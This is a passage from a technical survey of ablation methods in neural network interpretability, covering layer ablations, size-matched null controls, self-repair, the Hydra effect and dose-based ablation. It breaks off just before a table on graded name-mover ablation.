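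Removing the critical layers lowered accuracy by 60–80% from the baseline. The largest drops came at layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, and these locations stayed largely the same across the variants. When the blocks were ablated separately, attention and MLP both contributed at Qwen's layer 23, while the MLP accounted for nearly the whole drop at Llama's layer 18. On 1,000 trivia questions, the largest drops were only 10–30%. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, but with 500 problems the standard error of a difference in accuracy is at most about 3 points, even without pairing the answers by problem. Chance therefore can't explain the main result, though it could change the order of the layers with small effects.

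Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on specialised layers. Their evidence for where the drops occur is strong, but their interpretation is less certain. A written solution has many steps, and one wrong step spoils it, so the same damage per token would lower scores more on mathematics than on trivia. In the sample answers they print, the ablated models set up the problem correctly but then divided incorrectly. Qwen without layer 23 computed 120/0.4 as 2,400, and Llama without layer 15 computed 20/8 as 4. Two examples are weak evidence, but they fit a loss of arithmetic at least as well as a loss of reasoning.

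*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* extends the sweep to models that combine attention with mechanisms that need less computation. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 linear attention layers interspersed with 6 ordinary attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with an attention path and a Mamba-2 path in parallel. The most damaging single components to remove were attention layer 15 and linear attention layer 0 in Qwen, and the first Mamba-2 path in Falcon.

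The deltas for Qwen and Falcon measure different interventions. In Qwen, the ablation skips the entire layer, including its MLP, so the delta for "attention layer 15" covers more than attention. In Falcon, it zeroes one path and leaves the other path and the MLP running, so the paper advises against comparing the sizes of the two models' deltas. Even within Qwen, the ablations differ in how much they remove. Removing all the linear layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337 and removing all the attention layers raised it to 625, but the first ablation removed three times as many layers.

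For Falcon, the researchers also removed one kind of path from a third of the blocks at a time. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from baselines of 56.8% on MMLU and 40% on GSM8K.

| Blocks affected | Mamba-2 removed: MMLU | Mamba-2 removed: GSM8K | Attention removed: MMLU | Attention removed: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | −31.3 | −38 | −29.0 | −36 |
| Middle third | −11.4 | −12 | −12.7 | −40 |
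| Late third | −3.0 | −24 | −1.5 | −14 |

On MMLU, with 2,000 questions, the damage clearly declines with depth. The GSM8K ablations used only 50 problems. Removing Mamba-2 from the late third seems to do twice the harm of removing it from the middle, but the scores were 8 and 14 correct answers, a gap that chance could easily produce. The drop to zero without the middle attention paths is far too large to be chance, though 0 out of 50 is hardly different from the 2 out of 50 without the early ones.

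The two accuracies alone aren't enough to tell whether the 1.5-point drop on MMLU for late attention is real. The drop implies a net loss of about 30 correct answers, which could come from 45 answers changing from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, or from 315 changing to wrong and 285 to right. McNemar's test would give strong evidence of an effect in the first case, but the second would be compatible with no effect.

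## Checking a difference against a perturbation of the same size

A delta can be statistically reliable and still reveal little about what the component computed. Ablating a component removes its information about the input, but it also moves the residual stream some distance at some depth. If any movement of that size at that depth disrupts the later layers, the ablation will hurt performance whatever the component was computing. Running more prompts doesn't separate the two explanations, because either would produce a reliable delta.

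Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compare ablation with a size-matched null. This is a control run that changes the same component's output by as much as the ablation does, measured by vector length, but in an unrelated direction. They study an image classifier, so their results don't transfer directly to language models, but the method can be used on any model with a residual stream.

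### Building the null

Replacing a component's output A(x) with its average μ is the same as adding the vector u = μ − A(x) to the residual stream. The null keeps A(x) and adds a scrambled copy of u instead.

```
for each component c and each input x:
    base = m(unmodified model, x)
    u    = mu - (output of c on x)
    real = m(model with u added to the output of c, x) - base
    for each of 10 random orderings:
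        null = m(model with reordered u added to the output of c, x) - base
    C = (average of null) - real
```

Suppose u has four channels (entries), (3, −1, 0, 2). Shuffling them might give (0, 2, 3, −1), and flipping the signs of some might give (−3, −1, 0, −2). All three vectors have length √14. The experimenter draws each random ordering once per component and uses it for all tokens and inputs.

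Kousar and Zia call C the content effect. The baseline cancels in the subtraction, so for accuracy, in percentage points,

C = 100 · E[correct(null) − correct(real)]

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E averages over the inputs. A positive C means that the real ablation did more harm than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

C compares two kinds of damage rather than splitting one of them into parts. A C of zero shows that losing the component's output reduced accuracy as much as an arbitrary disturbance did. It doesn't prove that the two losses happened the same way, since the null run still contains the component's information. The evidence for fragility is stronger when real and null damage rise and fall together across many components.

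### Real and null damage in MambaVision

MambaVision sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its later layers contain mixers, which move information between patches of the image. Each mixer is either ordinary attention or Mamba, which reads the patches in sequence and carries forward a running summary. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has 12 mixers. Counting by depth, mixers 1–4 and 9–10 are Mamba, and 5–8 and 11–12 are attention. Kousar and Zia also tested two larger versions, S with 12 mixers and B with 15.

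They ran every ablation, and ten shuffled nulls for each, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. To check that the null doesn't always match the real ablation, they applied the same procedure to DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers with 12 attention blocks each and no Mamba mixers. DeiT-Small works at one resolution throughout, while Swin-T lowers its resolution in stages, as MambaVision does.

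The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with C computed before rounding.

| Ablated component | Real delta | Null delta | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, mixer 1 (Mamba) | −0.28 | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| MambaVision-T, mixer 5 (attention) | −1.13 | −1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, mixer 6 (attention) | −0.58 | −0.62 | −0.04 |
| MambaVision-T, mixer 12 (attention) | −0.23 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
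| Swin-T, block 4 | −1.92 | −0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, block 12 | −0.81 | −2.06 | −1.25 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 1 | −1.36 | −10.11 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 2 | −9.66 | −5.44 | +4.22 |

In an ordinary ablation sweep of MambaVision-T, mixer 5 would rank as the most important, and a paired test against the intact model clearly shows that its delta is real. But a shuffled perturbation of the same size does at least as much harm. Across the 12 mixers, the damage from ablation and the damage from the shuffled perturbation have a rank correlation of 0.83, and only mixer 12 shows a content effect after Holm's correction.

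Kousar and Zia also ran an equivalence test to check whether the average content effect was close enough to zero to ignore. They set a margin of ±0.10 points before the ten-permutation runs, partly because the null damage of a single mixer varied between permutations with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08. Averaged over the mixers of MambaVision-T, C is −0.016, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well inside the margin. In the attention-only models, the real ablation did more damage than its null, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T, so the method can detect content effects.

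The average is a weak basis for comparing models, though. Positive and negative effects cancel, leaving DeiT-Small with an average C of only −0.11 and Swin-T with +0.07. Ablations also caused a smaller average loss in MambaVision-T (0.34 points) than in Swin-T (1.66) or DeiT-Small (2.10), and a mixer whose removal lowers the score by 0.1 points is unlikely to show a content effect of a whole point.

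### Scaling the content effect by the damage

To allow for this, Kousar and Zia divide the typical size of C by the typical size of the damage. With d_b for the accuracy lost by ablating block b, and v_b for the sampling variance of C_b, the content share is

R = √( Σ max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ d_b² )

Squaring prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but it also makes random error add to the total. Subtracting v_b removes this addition on average. Suppose ablating two blocks worsens performance by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and their content effects are +0.3 and −0.4, each with a variance of 0.01. The average C is −0.05, but R is √((0.08 + 0.15)/1.25), or 0.43.

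R is 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, so content matters about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T, relative to the damage. Kousar and Zia conclude that the damage from removing one mixer is small and mostly positional. They don't claim that MambaVision lacks content effects found in similar attention-only models.

The name "content share" overstates what R measures, because squaring also discards the sign. In DeiT-Small, about three quarters of the numerator comes from layer 1, where the shuffled perturbation did far more harm than the real ablation. This suggests that the null was harsh and is little evidence that the layer's content was valuable. Without layer 1, the formula gives about 0.46. Swin-T's low value also depends on a single block. Ablating its first block causes a 6.65-point drop, which accounts for 70% of the denominator. In the two later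 stages, which run at the same resolutions as MambaVision's mixers, R is 0.44. A report that gives R should therefore print the individual C values next to it.

### Fragile positions

Content explains little of the difference between mixers, so the size and location of the perturbation should explain more. Kousar and Zia divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the residual stream it entered. At the six attention positions of MambaVision-T, null damage rose almost linearly with this ratio, by 5.4 percentage points per unit. Mixer 5 received the largest perturbation, 0.30 of the stream's length, and had the largest loss.

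Ablating mixer 2 (Mamba) or mixer 6 (attention) changes the stream by about the same proportion, 0.19, but worsens performance by 0.08 points at mixer 2 and 0.58 at mixer 6. A disturbance of a given size therefore does several times more harm where an attention mixer writes to the stream than where a Mamba mixer does, and its content makes little difference.

In each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba mixers come before all the attention mixers, so a difference between types is also a difference in depth. It therefore doesn't establish that attention is the fragile mechanism. The null can't separate type from depth, because it disturbs the same mixer at the same depth as the ablation. Separating them would require models that arrange the two types in different orders.

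### Accuracy, log-probability and rank disagree

The ablations and the nulls have nearly equal effects on accuracy, but not on log-probability. Ablating any of the first four Mamba mixers of MambaVision-T lowers the log-probability of the correct class by 0.009 to 0.045 nats more than the nulls do. For mixers 11 and 12, the nulls lower it by 0.04 to 0.10 nats more than ablation does. Mixer 12's content effect is therefore negative in log-probability, although it is positive in accuracy. Across the mixers, the two measures are practically uncorrelated (0.06).

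Kousar and Zia resolve the conflict with a third measure, the rank of the correct class when the classes are sorted by logit. Rescaling all the logits changes a model's confidence but not this order. They use log(1 + rank), with rank 0 for a correct answer. Ablating mixer 5 raises this score by 0.0238, compared with 0.0235 for the shuffled null and 0.0229 for the sign-flipped null. Averaged over all the mixers, the content effect is 2% of the real damage against one null and 8% against the other. The differences in log-probability therefore seem to reflect changes in confidence more than changes in how highly the model ranks the correct class.

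That reading is plausible because MambaVision was trained on blended images and softened labels, which discourage confident predictions. MambaVision-T gives its top answer an average probability of 0.61, although it is right 82% of the time. An intervention that does some damage but also sharpens the predictions can therefore lower accuracy while raising the average log-probability of the correct class. In Swin-T, by contrast, eleven of the twelve blocks have a significant content effect in rank.

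### Removing all the mixers of one type

The small content effects apply to one mixer at a time. When Kousar and Zia ablated all six attention mixers of MambaVision-T together, accuracy fell by 20.58 points, or 6.96 times the sum of the six separate losses. Ablating all six Mamba mixers cost 3.90 points, or 3.67 times the sum. (A later section covers why joint effects need not equal the sum of separate ones.)

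A null for a group of mixers has to match the angles between their perturbations as well as the size of each one. Two perturbations of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they point the same way, but only √2 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each mixer's perturbation separately destroys any alignment between them. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null that used the same shuffled order for all the mixers in a stage, which leaves the angles unchanged.

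| Group in MambaVision-T | Real delta | Separate shuffles | Shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba mixers | −3.90 | −1.27 | −1.80 |
| Six attention mixers | −20.58 | −4.22 | −7.81 |

Alignment accounts for less than half of the gap. The shared shuffle of the attention mixers causes a loss 2.52 times the sum of its single-mixer losses, compared with 6.96 times for the real ablation, and leaves a content effect of 12.77 points. The larger models show the same pattern, with ratios of up to 8.44 for real ablations and at most 2.52 for aligned nulls. This is good evidence that the attention mixers jointly carry something the model depends on, even though the effects of ablating them one at a time look like sensitivity to perturbation.

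For pairs of mixers, the aligned null explains much more. In 9 of the 66 pairs, ablating both mixers did significantly more damage than the two separate ablations combined, and each of the 9 consists of two mixers of the same type. Kousar and Zia ran nulls on the four strongest, all attention pairs. With separate shuffles, the excess nearly vanished. With a shared shuffle, most of it returned, and the real ablation still did significantly more damage only for mixers 5 and 6. An experimenter who used only separate shuffles would have wrongly concluded that the excess in the other three pairs was specific to content.

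### Is the null itself abnormal?

Shuffling preserves a perturbation's length but can move a large value into a channel whose values are normally small. Later layers may react strongly to such a vector for reasons unrelated to the ablation, which may be why the null did so much damage in the first layer of DeiT-Small. In MambaVision, a null that is too damaging could hide a real content effect, because the ablation's damage is compared with the null's.

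Flipping signs avoids this, because every channel keeps its magnitude. It is also a weaker control, because about half of the channels keep their sign, and in those channels the null is identical to the real ablation. With three sign-flipped nulls per mixer, Kousar and Zia obtained an average C of −0.005 in MambaVision-T, with a 90% interval from −0.036 to +0.030. The null damage at mixer 5 was again at least as large as the real damage. Unusual channel values therefore don't explain the result for this model, although mixer 11 shows a significant content effect against the sign-flipped null and did not against the shuffled one.

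As a further check, Kousar and Zia replaced each mixer's output with its output on another image, which is a value the mixer really produces. The damage ranked the 12 mixers almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96. It was significantly larger than under mean ablation at seven mixers and significantly smaller at none. Kousar and Zia count this in favour of fragility, since the difference between two outputs is about √2 times as long as one output's distance from the mean. But resampling also gives later layers information about the wrong image, so the content explanation predicts extra damage too. The check shows that the ranking doesn't depend on artificial values, but it can't confirm the equivalence because its perturbations are not size-matched.

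One permutation per component isn't enough to estimate its content effect. In MambaVision-B, three mixers appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one permutation, but with ten the effects shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09. For the first block of Swin-T, the estimate fell from 1.65 to 0.32.

The close match between real and null damage also depends on the images. It holds for clean images, but when Kousar and Zia added visual noise to 10,000 of the images, ablating mixer 1 did 4.1 points more damage than its null, while at mixer 5 the null did 4.0 points more damage than the ablation. The comparison also depends on computing μ from the right kind of input. On larger versions of the images, the average content effect was +0.23 points with means from images of that size, but vanished with means from the original size. The mismatched means added the same irrelevant shift to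 the real and null perturbations, which hid the difference between them.

### Controls in language models

Language model researchers more often match the number of components than the size of the perturbation. Huang compared the five selected copying heads of GPT-2 small with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. Ablating the selected heads changed the log-probability by −0.412 nats on average, compared with −0.029 for random heads and −0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of the random draws had as large an effect as the selected heads. The layer-matched sets make it less likely that the effect arises because those layers are unusually sensitive to ablation, but the selected heads may also write larger vectors than their neighbours, which this control doesn't adjust for.

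Matching the number of components removed can mislead when one component is critical. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* compares removing all six attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B with removing six random layers. Removing the attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, while the five random draws averaged 41,154. The paper reports that one of those draws included layer 0 and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so they did less harm than removing attention, even though the mean over all five makes attention look unusually safe to remove. Accuracy could hardly have distinguished the two conditions, because its mean had fallen to about 0.2 in both.

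Other studies match size, but for patches that add information. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) examines models in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and activates only a few for each token. In a Qwen3 model, restoring a selected expert's clean output recovered 0.459 more of the fact score than restoring another active expert from the same layer. Scaling both patches to the length of the shorter one reduced this advantage to 0.188. Size therefore accounts for part of the apparent specificity, but shrinking a patch also weakens the information it carries, so the drop of 0.271 isn't purely an artefact. In Mixtral, another model of this type, the selected expert did slightly worse than the alternative both before and after scaling.

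*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) includes this control in its effect measure. For three small language models, it adjusts each patch's effect for the effect of a random perturbation of equal length, and measures both effects against unmodified runs from the same batch.

A random perturbation may affect the model too little to be a fair control. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced residual-stream vectors in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder's approximations of them. The KL divergence from the intact model was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as when he substituted random points at the same distance from the original vectors. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector lies mostly in directions that later layers barely use, so this comparison may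 exaggerate how faulty the autoencoders are.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore took the difference between two unrelated real activations, scaled it to the required length, and used it as a control. The autoencoder's errors no longer looked exceptional by comparison, although how closely they matched the control varied between layers. They also found that perturbations did more damage when they subtracted part of the original activation. This complicates any null for ablation, because an ablation always subtracts the component's own output. Some of C could come from subtraction in general rather than from what the component computed.

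Random noise can also be far too harsh a comparison. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model with the version its developers adapted to process images. The adapted version scored 9.6 points lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Changing the original model's attention and MLP weights by random amounts of the same relative size lowered the score by 61.4 points. These experiments changed weights, not activations, but they show that two perturbations aren't comparable just because they are the same size.

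A language-model sweep can include a third null, based on Lee and Heimersheim's method, alongside shuffling and sign-flipping. The experimenter takes the component's outputs on two other prompts, subtracts one from the other and scales the difference to the length of u. This perturbation lies along a direction in which the component's output varies between prompts, but it isn't the change that the ablation makes on the prompt under test.

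## Small differences that hide large contributions

A delta can be misleadingly small when later parts of the model make up for an ablated component. The output may then barely change, even if the component was supplying much of the answer. In GPT-2 small, the three main name mover heads together contribute almost as much to the IOI logit difference as its full value, yet removing all three lowers it by only about 11%.

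### Direct and total effects

The delta from an ablation sweep is a total effect, which includes the effects of any changes the ablation causes in later components. The direct effect is only the part that reaches the output without passing through later components.

No ablation is needed to compute direct effects. Since the final residual stream is a sum, holding the final normalisation factor at its value in the intact run makes the step from stream to logits linear, and each logit splits into one share per component:

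direct effect of c on token t = w(t) · C

Here C is the vector that component c adds to the stream, and w(t) is the vector that converts the stream into the logit of token t. For a logit difference, w("Mary") − w("John") replaces w(t). A single run of the unmodified model gives the direct effect of every component.

Direct and total effects can differ in either direction. In the IOI task, an early head that detects the repeated name has hardly any direct effect on the logit of "Mary", but ablating it does a lot of damage because later heads need its signal. The reverse case, a large direct effect with a small total effect, indicates self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

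self-repair = Δ(c, x) − change in the direct effect of c

Their example is a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. They ablate it by resampling from unrelated text, which reduces its direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else responded, the logit would fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A sweep that ranked heads by the change in the logit would rank this head equal to one that contributes 0.2 and triggers no self-repair.

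The 0.3 is a net figure. If some later components lost 0.1 because they relied on the head, others must have added 0.4. Rushing and Nanda call a negative result from the formula downstream breakage instead of self-repair when the head's direct effect is positive.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared the total effects of ablating blocks (the deltas from their factual-recall experiment) with the direct effects of the same blocks. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a block removes its direct contribution and may also break later blocks that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and outside the late layers the two measures were poorly correlated.

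To find out why ablation did less damage than expected, they ablated one attention block and recomputed the direct effects of all the others. In their example prompts, the attention block of layer 20 contributed much more after an earlier attention block was ablated, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. After the ablation, many of the later MLPs also lowered the logit of the model's top answer by less than before.

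The model was trained without dropout, so it can't have learned to compensate by training with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues describe these first examples as largely anecdotal.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether the effect also appears when a single head is ablated on ordinary text. They resampled each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of the model's training text. For many heads, the average drop in the correct token's logit was smaller than the direct effect. They also found self-repair in many later heads across several model families when they looked only at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

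The repair was partial and irregular. Ablating the same head could lower the correct logit by more than the head's direct effect on one token, lower it very little on another, and raise it on a third. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect. A researcher therefore can't correct a sweep by assuming that a fixed share of every head's effect, say 70%, has been repaired.

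Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation. With Pythia's parallel blocks, no attention block or MLP reads the output of a head in the last layer, yet some of these heads showed self-repair too. The normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. With S for that factor in the intact run and S′ for the factor after the ablation, the change in the correct token's logit is

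Δ = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and the normalisation amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, which gives a delta of −0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce the self-repair in the example above, even if no other component's output changes.

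For one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects overall. Using the logit difference doesn't avoid this, because normalisation multiplies both logits by the same ratio.

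Suppressing components are another partial cause. Rushing and Nanda traced the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in late MLPs to small sets of neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt. Such erasure can look like repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds, so the pair contributes 0.6. Ablating the head removes both the 1.0 and the subtraction. The delta is −0.6 and the direct effect falls by 1.0, so the formula gives 0.4 of self-repair even though no other component has compensated for the head. The delta correctly measures what the model loses without the head, while the direct effect measures what the head writes before the subtraction.

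### Where the name movers' contribution goes

The IOI circuit allows a more detailed account, because Wang and colleagues had documented eight backup name movers, heads that copy the correct name more strongly once the main name movers are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* replaced the outputs of the three main heads with zeros on 96 prompts from a single template. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 0.28. (A later test in the same paper gives a fall from 2.583 to 2.357, or 0.23. The comparison below uses 0.28.)

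| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Direct effect of the 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Direct effect of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(Changes are computed before rounding. MLPs and other parts of the model supply the rest of the logit difference.) Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, although they had contributed 2.52 directly. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24, or 89% of that direct contribution. Ablating the eight backups as well makes the drop 1.30.

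The paper credits the backups with preserving the answer, but its figures show that the other 133 heads changed by slightly more. Together, those heads lowered the logit difference in the intact model and raised it after the name movers were removed. They include 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the correct name but, as Wang and colleagues noticed, do so less when the name movers are missing. A good part of the repair therefore seems to come from weaker suppression, not backups.

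### Conditional co-ablation

An ordinary sweep would not find the backups. Ablating one of them in the intact model lowers the logit difference by about 0.05 on average. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes a sweep in two states. The researcher first names a primary set S, here the three name movers. Each remaining head u then gets ablated once with S present and once with S removed, and its score is the growth in the size of its effect:

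growth(u) = E(effect of ablating u, with S removed) − E(effect of ablating u, with S present)

Each effect is measured from its own baseline run. For the first term, that is the run with S already removed, so the damage done by removing S doesn't count towards u. The size E is computed from the changes in all the logits. With v(t) for the change in the logit of token t and p(t) for the token's probability in the intact model,

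E = Σ p(t) · (v(t) − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p(t) · v(t)

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. It is zero if all logits move by the same amount, and for small changes it is about twice the KL divergence. Because it squares the changes, a high growth score shows that a head has come to matter more but not whether it now helps or hurts. With 141 candidate heads, the two sweeps and their baselines take 284 runs per prompt.

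The case for removing S rests on a small constructed model in which a primary component supplies q and a backup supplies b:

output = q + (1 − q) · b

In the intact model, q and b are both 1. The backup is multiplied by zero, so ablating it changes nothing and the gradient with respect to it is zero. A component n that is equally active but doesn't appear in the formula has the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as the backup, so no score computed from these three quantities can distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Removing the primary component sets q to 0, which makes the output equal b. Ablating the backup then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

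The researchers tested how well the score ranked the eight documented backups above the other heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
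| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from subtracting each head's effect with the name movers intact from its effect with them removed. Ranking heads only by their effect with the name movers removed gives 0.758, because that ranking also includes heads that already mattered before the removal. Applying the same subtraction to the gradient-based score raises its result from 0.665 to 0.938, almost as high as conditional co-ablation.

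Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, because a score with a high ROC-AUC can still rank some of the 133 other heads near the top. Other measurements on the intact model identify the backups better than the one that scored 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes rise and fall with those of the name movers gives an ROC-AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the correct name gives 0.96. The impossibility argument doesn't cover these two rankings, because they use extra knowledge of the name movers or of what they attend to.

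Two checks make the IOI result more convincing. In the first, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, size of output change and depth. Removing those sets instead of the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to about 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size doesn't expose the backups. The second check used a new list of backups, because Wang and colleagues had identified the original ones by removing the name movers, which favours any method that does the same. The researchers made the new list without removing any heads, choosing five that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation scored 0.444.

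To test whether the backups carry out the repair, which ranking alone doesn't establish, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by another 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

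Evidence from outside the documented circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests with other sets of primary heads and other prompts in GPT-2 small, the growth score had a mean rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair measured by holding one head at a time. In eight other models, the researchers removed the heads that continue repeated sequences, along with the 10 remaining heads that had the highest growth scores. In every model, removing those 10 did more damage than removing random heads in their place, by an average factor of 6.7. Choosing the heads with a gradient-based score from the intact models worked as well, with an average factor of 6.9.

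The method also needs a primary set to start from. One of the three name movers was enough for a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score to 0.74. Self-repair shrinks the deltas of primary heads, so their direct effects are a better guide to which heads belong in the set.

### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components already opposed the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than bringing backups into action. Complete removal can't show which view is right because it tests only one level of loss, so they varied the loss in steps.

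The study's prompts ask whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. The output measure is a margin, the average logit of the correct answer's tokens (such as "true" and "True") minus that of the wrong answer's. In each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), the researchers found a core of one or two neurons that carries more than half of this margin. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statements removes 53 to 57% of the margin.

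Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m for the midpoint of the two, a replacement value v has the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a(x′) − a(x))

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was. At 0 the neuron sits halfway and no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has its partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the activations 6 and 2 on the two statements of pair P and 4.5 and 3.5 on those of pair Q, with the higher value on the true statement. Its mean over the dataset is 4.5, and the prompt drawn for resampling gives 5. Ablating it on the true statements then gives these doses:

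| Replacement | Dose on P | Dose on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −8 |
| Mean (4.5) | +0.25 | +1 |
| Resample (5) | +0.5 | +2 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation replaces the signal that the statement is true with a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as the pair's own in P and eight times as strong in Q. On the false statement of P, the dose is +2, so zero ablation strengthens the existing signal. Mean ablation removes most of the signal on P and changes nothing on Q. The midpoint is 4 in both pairs, but Q's activations are closer together, so the same replacement value is further from the midpoint relative to the gap between them. In all three conventional methods, the dose depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt. If compensation depends on the dose, this variation could explain some of the irregularity that Rushing and Nanda observed, although ordinary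 text has no matched partner from which to compute a dose.

### A straight line between dose and contribution

To measure how another component r responds, Ahmad and colleagues first set the core to a chosen dose. They then replace r's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the mirror-image dose, and record how much of the margin disappears. This amount, E, is r's delta with the sign reversed, so a positive E means that r supports the correct verdict. They propose that

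E(λ) = own + γ · λ

where "own" is what r contributes when the core is neutral and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. A component with a positive slope, a relay, passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral illustrates the law. Its fitted values are −0.39 for "own" and −0.40 for γ, so it should lower the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, lower it by 0.39 with the core neutral, and have almost no effect with the core inverted. Its measured contributions were about −0.76 in the intact model and +0.04 with the core inverted. In a study that only compared the model before and after an ablation, this neuron would seem to compensate for the ablation, although it had only stopped lowering the margin.

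The researchers examined 81 directions downstream of the core across the four models, where a direction is a single neuron or a similarly small part of an attention head or MLP. After correction for multiple tests, 68 had slopes different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for components in general, because the researchers chose directions whose output vocabulary relates to truth or falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

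A non-zero slope shows that a component responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. For a few of the 68, a line explained only about a tenth of the variation when the fit used one "own" value for both true and false statements. Using a separate value for each class raised the median share explained to between 82 and 91%, depending on the model. In a better test of linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation at these new doses. The researchers acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. The responses flatten out past −1, so the law can't predict the effect of a zero ablation that corresponds to a dose of −2 or −8.

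The weights also partly predict the size of the slopes. A direction's slope tended to be steeper when the core's output vector aligned better with the weights through which that direction reads the residual stream (rank correlation 0.73). But this alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so the relationship is not specific to compensation.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the components that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because the two studies used different interventions. Swapping in a partner's value needn't shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a head usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't carry over to deletions.

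### Recruited or released?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes dormant backups that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a coupling that was active all along. Both accounts assume the same fixed weights, so in one sense any response to an ablation was present beforehand. Experiments can test the shape of that response. A dormant backup's response would stay flat until the loss from the ablation passed some threshold and then rise, whereas an already active coupling would respond in proportion to the loss from the start.

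*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a graded test that scales the three name movers' outputs down in steps. The last column gives the average drop from also ablating one of the documented backups.

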